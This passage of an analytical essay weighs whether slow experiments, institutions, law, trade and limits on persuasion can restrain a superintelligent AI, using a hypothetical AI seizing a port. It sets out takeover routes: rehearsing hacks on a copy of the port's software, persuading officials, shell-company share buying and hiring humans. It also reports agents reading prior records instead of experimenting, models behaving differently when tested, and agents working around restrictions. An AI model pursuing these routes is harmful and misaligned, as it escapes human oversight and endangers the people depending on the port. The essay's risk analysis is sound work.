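Luuk calls the fixed length of tests the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might invent quicker tests. If it spent 60 days developing a method that cut each 30-day test to 3 days, the ten advances would take about 93 days in total instead of 330. Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that needs testing, which is why the example includes the 60 days. He concedes that better instruments could make all later tests much faster and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

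The agents also test one hypothesis at a time. With 20 laboratories working at once, someone who chose at random from a list where one hypothesis in ten was good would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success in each 30-day round. They would wait 34 days on average, almost the same as the superintelligence's 33 days with one laboratory. More laboratories can therefore substitute for intelligence, as long as good hypotheses aren't too rare and the search isn't too large. Luuk cites an estimate of 10<sup>33</sup> possible drug-like molecules, which no number of laboratories could work through.

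Extra laboratories cannot shorten a series of tests when each test depends on the result of the one before. Ten such tests of 30 days each take at least 300 days. Luuk points out that running many laboratories also requires money and permission, which an AI acting against people's will would have to obtain.

A more serious limitation is that the model fixes the list of hypotheses in advance. All the simulated agents make roughly the same discoveries, and intelligence affects only how soon. A real superintelligence might think of hypotheses that aren't on the list, or find a general theory that settles fifty of them at once. Waiting for test results, for example, explains only part of the long delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes. The model can't represent this kind of advantage, so its ceiling applies only to choosing among known options.

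Luuk grants that an AI might already have all the knowledge it needs, in which case the slowness of experiments would not protect anyone. If not, it might take the missing results from someone else. The British research agency ARIA (2026) tests whether AI agents can discover the rules of hidden simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments. An AI with access to a drug company's unpublished results could skip years of work in the same way.

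### Tests in the laboratory and on a computer

An AI doesn't need to be right most of the time when physical tests are cheap and can run side by side. For example, AI can design proteins meant to attach to particular targets, and a laboratory can make and test many designs at once. If each design had an independent one in a hundred chance of working, a batch of 300 would still have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

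Turning a protein that attaches to its target into a medicine still takes a long time. Luuk says the later stages of drug development typically take weeks to months for toxicity tests, years for clinical trials and decades for long-term effects. An AI whose protein designs always attached to their targets would save some early laboratory work, but it could shorten the later stages only by sending fewer bad drugs into them.

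A computer can replace some tests altogether, as AlphaFold has for many protein structures. Engineers simulate a computer chip extensively before they manufacture it, because a mistake found afterwards can delay the chip by months. After more than a thousand nuclear tests, the United States stopped exploding its weapons in 1992, and its laboratories turned to simulation supported by smaller experiments. In each case people already had a lot of data or knew the relevant laws well, so they could check the simulation against reality. Nobody has a simulation of the human body accurate enough to replace a clinical trial.

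### Fast tests and slow tests

In software, an AI can often test an idea in seconds, undo it and try another. This is partly why AI could port Bun so quickly. Luuk accepts that his argument is weakest here. But some digital tests are slow. Training a large AI model can take months, and a company has to wait until next year to see whether customers renew their subscriptions then.

Experiments in biology and manufacturing are slower because cells take time to grow and machines take time to wear out. Engineers can speed up some tests with more heat or heavier loads, but then they have to check that the results predict ordinary wear. An AI that invented a robot for seizing the port would have to build prototypes, find out why they broke and set up production, probably with parts from suppliers who have other customers.

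An AI in a hurry would therefore have good reason to choose a plan that needed no inventions. It could practise breaking into a copy of the port's software thousands of times in an afternoon, and the cranes it would then control have already worked for years.

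## Whether laws, markets and organisations can hold a more capable agent

An AI that took over existing cranes would not need a laboratory, but it would need permission or a way around it. In Luuk's simulations, a superintelligent agent lost much of its advantage in digital work when it had to wait for authorisation, but a real agent could try to persuade an official to sign the permit.

### How institutions restrain clever people

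A port's finance director usually understands its accounts far better than the board members who oversee her. If she tried to steal from the port, she would still face obstacles that don't depend on the board being as clever as she is. The money belongs to the port, so the bank pays it out only on an authorised signature. She can approve a payment, but somebody else records it and a third person releases it. An auditor who could never have devised the fraud may notice that the bank's figures don't match the port's. If the port raises its charges to cover the losses, shipowners can go elsewhere. And if the fraud is discovered, she will have the police, the courts and every future employer against her.

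How an institution divides authority can matter more than how easily its members give way. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one official to approve something improper:

- If approval takes three officials who decide independently, the AI succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent.
- If any one of ten officials can approve it alone, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 97 per cent.

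The low figure depends on the three officials deciding independently. An argument that persuades the first official may also persuade the other two, and if all three consult the same AI adviser, they may in effect provide only one check.

Audits deter a finance director from stealing, even when they miss most thefts, because she has a career to lose. If auditors catch one thief in five, and being caught would cost her £1 million in future earnings, stealing £100,000 would cost her £200,000 on average.

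Such safeguards also fail against people. Bernard Madoff ran a fraudulent investment business for well over a decade, although an outside analyst repeatedly warned the American regulator. The fraud collapsed in 2008, when clients asked for more money back than he had.

### Knowledge that no single mind holds

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a different reason to doubt that one very clever agent could run everything. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the facts an economy depends on exist "solely as the dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" that separate people have. At a port, a crane driver knows which cable sticks in cold weather, and a shipping agent knows which customer would pay extra for an early berth. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers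 use less of it, even if they don't know why.

Hayek was arguing against central planning by people, and part of his case weakens when the planner can process far more information. Athenarium's *Knowledge, organisation and (de-)centralisation* quotes his own condition that the answer would follow from the facts only for "a mind to which all these facts were simultaneously known". An AI that read every sensor, invoice and message at the port would come much closer to this than any planner of Hayek's day, and copies of it could work beside every crane driver.

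Other parts of the case are stronger. Some facts don't exist until somebody has to choose. A customer may not know what an early berth is worth to him until a rival bids for it. People also hide facts, such as the lowest price they would accept. An AI could make good guesses about both kinds of fact, but faster processing wouldn't turn those guesses into observations.

Even if the argument is entirely correct, though, it gives the port little protection. It implies that nobody could run a whole economy well from one office, but an AI could take over the port without doing that. It could judge the port's value from market prices, as any buyer does, and then let the drivers and agents go on using what they know. Companies regularly take over rivals without knowing everything the rivals' staff know.

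### Law without shared values

In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care more about sharing laws with future robots than about sharing values with them. He reasoned that someone who had to move to another country would look for one where they could prosper and be safe from robbery, rather than choose by how its residents answered a survey about values.

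While robots were not yet vastly more capable than people, Hanson would want them to be able, law-abiding trading partners. Once they were vastly more capable, people would be more like pensioners choosing where to retire, with savings but few skills to sell. He thought people could still do well if the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves. A robot that robbed people would then be breaking the law that protected its own property.

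That is a real incentive, but a powerful group can sometimes escape it by applying the law among its own members and denying its protection to outsiders. European settlers in North America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there. One of Hanson's readers raised a related worry that the law restrains the powerful only if it can stop any one of them from gaining control of everything. That is more likely with many competing AIs than with a single dominant one, which would have no equals to punish it.

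Another reader pointed out that if engineers could make robots obey the law, they could presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that an AI that wanted people to have what they want would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Hanson's proposal is more attractive as a fallback if engineers can make an AI respect property but can't make it care about people.

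### Making trade pay better than conflict

AIs currently have no property or contracts of their own. The company that makes an AI owns it, and can retrain it or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this arrangement pushes both sides towards conflict. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's can expect the owner to replace it, so it has a reason to resist. The owner can foresee that resistance, and so has a reason to strike first.

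They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for the value of each outcome to the side making the choice.

| Choice | If the other side keeps the peace | If the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
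| Keep the peace, with trade | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But people and AIs could make billions of smaller bargains, such as trading computing power for a cancer cure. If the prospect of this trade raises the value of peace to 10, a side that expects peace does best by keeping it. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so each needs evidence of what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs these rights would provide some of that evidence.

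Property would also give an AI something to lose. A fine can't deter an AI that owns nothing and expects its owner to delete it anyway.

The plan requires people to have something worth selling to an AI that does everything better than they do. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees. An AI that was short of computer chips might pay dockers to do work that would otherwise use up its chips. But they concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply, which people need to survive. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the dockers' wages would be enough to live on.

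War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason to settle. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 per cent of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split. But the terms depend on each side's strength. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 per cent, it could expect about 93 per cent from fighting and would not settle for less. People might then avoid war by handing over the port.

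Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation ends if an AI can win with almost no effort or loss and needs nothing from people, but they argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point. To delay it, they would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets from people.

### An agent that may not fear punishment

Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, gives three reasons why penalties might not control a superintelligent agent. The companies that build agents may not want to include penalties that cost them business. It may be impossible to disable an agent that is more capable than its pursuers. And the agent's motives may be so unlike those of a person or a company that the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. Giving AIs property might help penalties deter them, but it wouldn't make a more capable agent any easier to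 disable.

Fear of the police is not the only reason most people obey the law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said they take an "internal point of view", treating rules as standards for judging their own conduct. An AI that did the same would obey when nobody was watching, and might respect the purpose of a law as well as its wording. Kolt says such an AI would be very difficult to design. Models often detect tests and behave differently during them, so it is hard to distinguish an AI that accepts the law from one that obeys only when watched.

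An AI could also do a lot of harm legally. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make the "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people might never notice. At the port, an AI might buy control through dozens of small companies, each holding too few shares to have to declare them. It wouldn't need legal standing of its own, because websites such as Rent-A-Human already let AI agents hire people to act for them.

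### Persuading the people in office

An AI doesn't have to break or bend a rule if it can persuade the person who applies it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far language models can shift opinions. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Several things made the models more persuasive, by very different amounts:

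- **Size.** Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points.
- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.
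- **Instructions.** Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- **Personalisation.** Using information about the person added about 0.4 points, and no method added more than one.

Larger models were still more persuasive, but at 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation, each extra point takes about four times as much computation as the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the best combination of the methods they tried would shift people by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points for people who disagreed at the start. About 30 per cent of the factual claims in such conversations were inaccurate. The researchers also mention theories that people can be persuaded only so far, which would eventually limit the gains.

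*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls personalisation decisive. It cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with AI, so the small effect they found is better evidence about personalisation.

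*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined studies of older models and found that they were not consistently more or less persuasive than people. Newer models have done better. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that American states charge residents. Talking to a model raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. The video lasted a minute at most, so some of the difference may come from longer exposure to the model. Telling GPT-4.1 to concentrate on information made it less persuasive here, so that technique doesn't work for every model.

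The hardest test so far put AI against skilled people with a strong reason to win. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, offered debaters prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They later had eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

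| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words a reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A port authority could impose the same limit on any AI that writes to its staff. The limit might not be enough against a superintelligence, whose arguments could also be better.

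In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Making a small gift to charity is hardly acting against one's own interest, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, but it does show that AI can beat professionals at changing behaviour as well as opinions.

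Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading would protect the port from a slow campaign to change the harbourmaster's mind, but not if he signed something irreversible before the effect faded.

None of these people held an office, risked a job or had colleagues checking their decision, and the AI couldn't bribe or threaten them. Persuasiveness is also a capability, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and gives an AI power only if it can reach someone with the authority to act. Banning private conversations between the AI and the harbourmaster might therefore do more to limit its power than training him to resist its arguments.

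### Limits on the makers and limits on the AI

The companies that make AI are a much easier target for governments because they have offices, bank accounts and executives who can go to prison. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were back in use on 1 July. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary arrangement in which the government would see leading models before release. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. The government used powers it already had to keep leading models out of use for nearly three weeks, but the episode doesn't show whether it could have withdrawn an AI that had copied itself to other people's computers.

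A company can also restrain itself. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December, the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments, and the delay doesn't bind any other company. Competition discourages a port from overcharging, but it penalises an AI company that waits.

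Limits on an AI itself have to work even when its maker doesn't control it. In tests, AI agents have already worked around restrictions. If an agent ran on servers that its maker couldn't reach, a court order against the maker would not stop it. Someone would have to find the servers and switch them off, or cut off the agent's money and human helpers.

### When the institution depends on AI

As a port authority relies more on its AI, it keeps the legal right to switch the AI off, but doing so costs more. Suppose that switching it off would close the port for a week and cost £20 million. A board that judged each incident separately would tolerate any breach that did less damage than that, so the AI could commit many breaches that each did £1 million of damage. If regular drills kept staff able to run the port by hand at half speed, switching the AI off would cost about £10 million, and the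 board could be stricter.

The same problem could arise in the legal system. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that some American judges use AI for research and drafting. AI might also come to decide which laws to enforce and against whom. An AI that helped write the rules for AI could make them more lenient. Kolt finds it "dizzyingly circular" to control AI through laws and institutions that AI increasingly creates.

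The separation of powers would protect people less in such a system. Kolt expects most legal AI to run on a handful of underlying models, so the AI that drafts a law and the AI that helps a judge interpret it might have the same flaws. The port would have the same weakness if its accounts, audits and security all ran on copies of one model. Using models from different companies would help somewhat.

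Kolt also warns of "legal disempowerment", in which people gradually lose the ability to understand or influence the law, even if no AI breaks it. Companies are a partial precedent, since they gained legal recognition and then used their wealth to shape the law in their favour. Governments have sometimes reasserted control. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil, which had dominated the American oil industry. The judges in that case didn't need Standard Oil to explain the evidence, but judges might need that help from a more capable AI.
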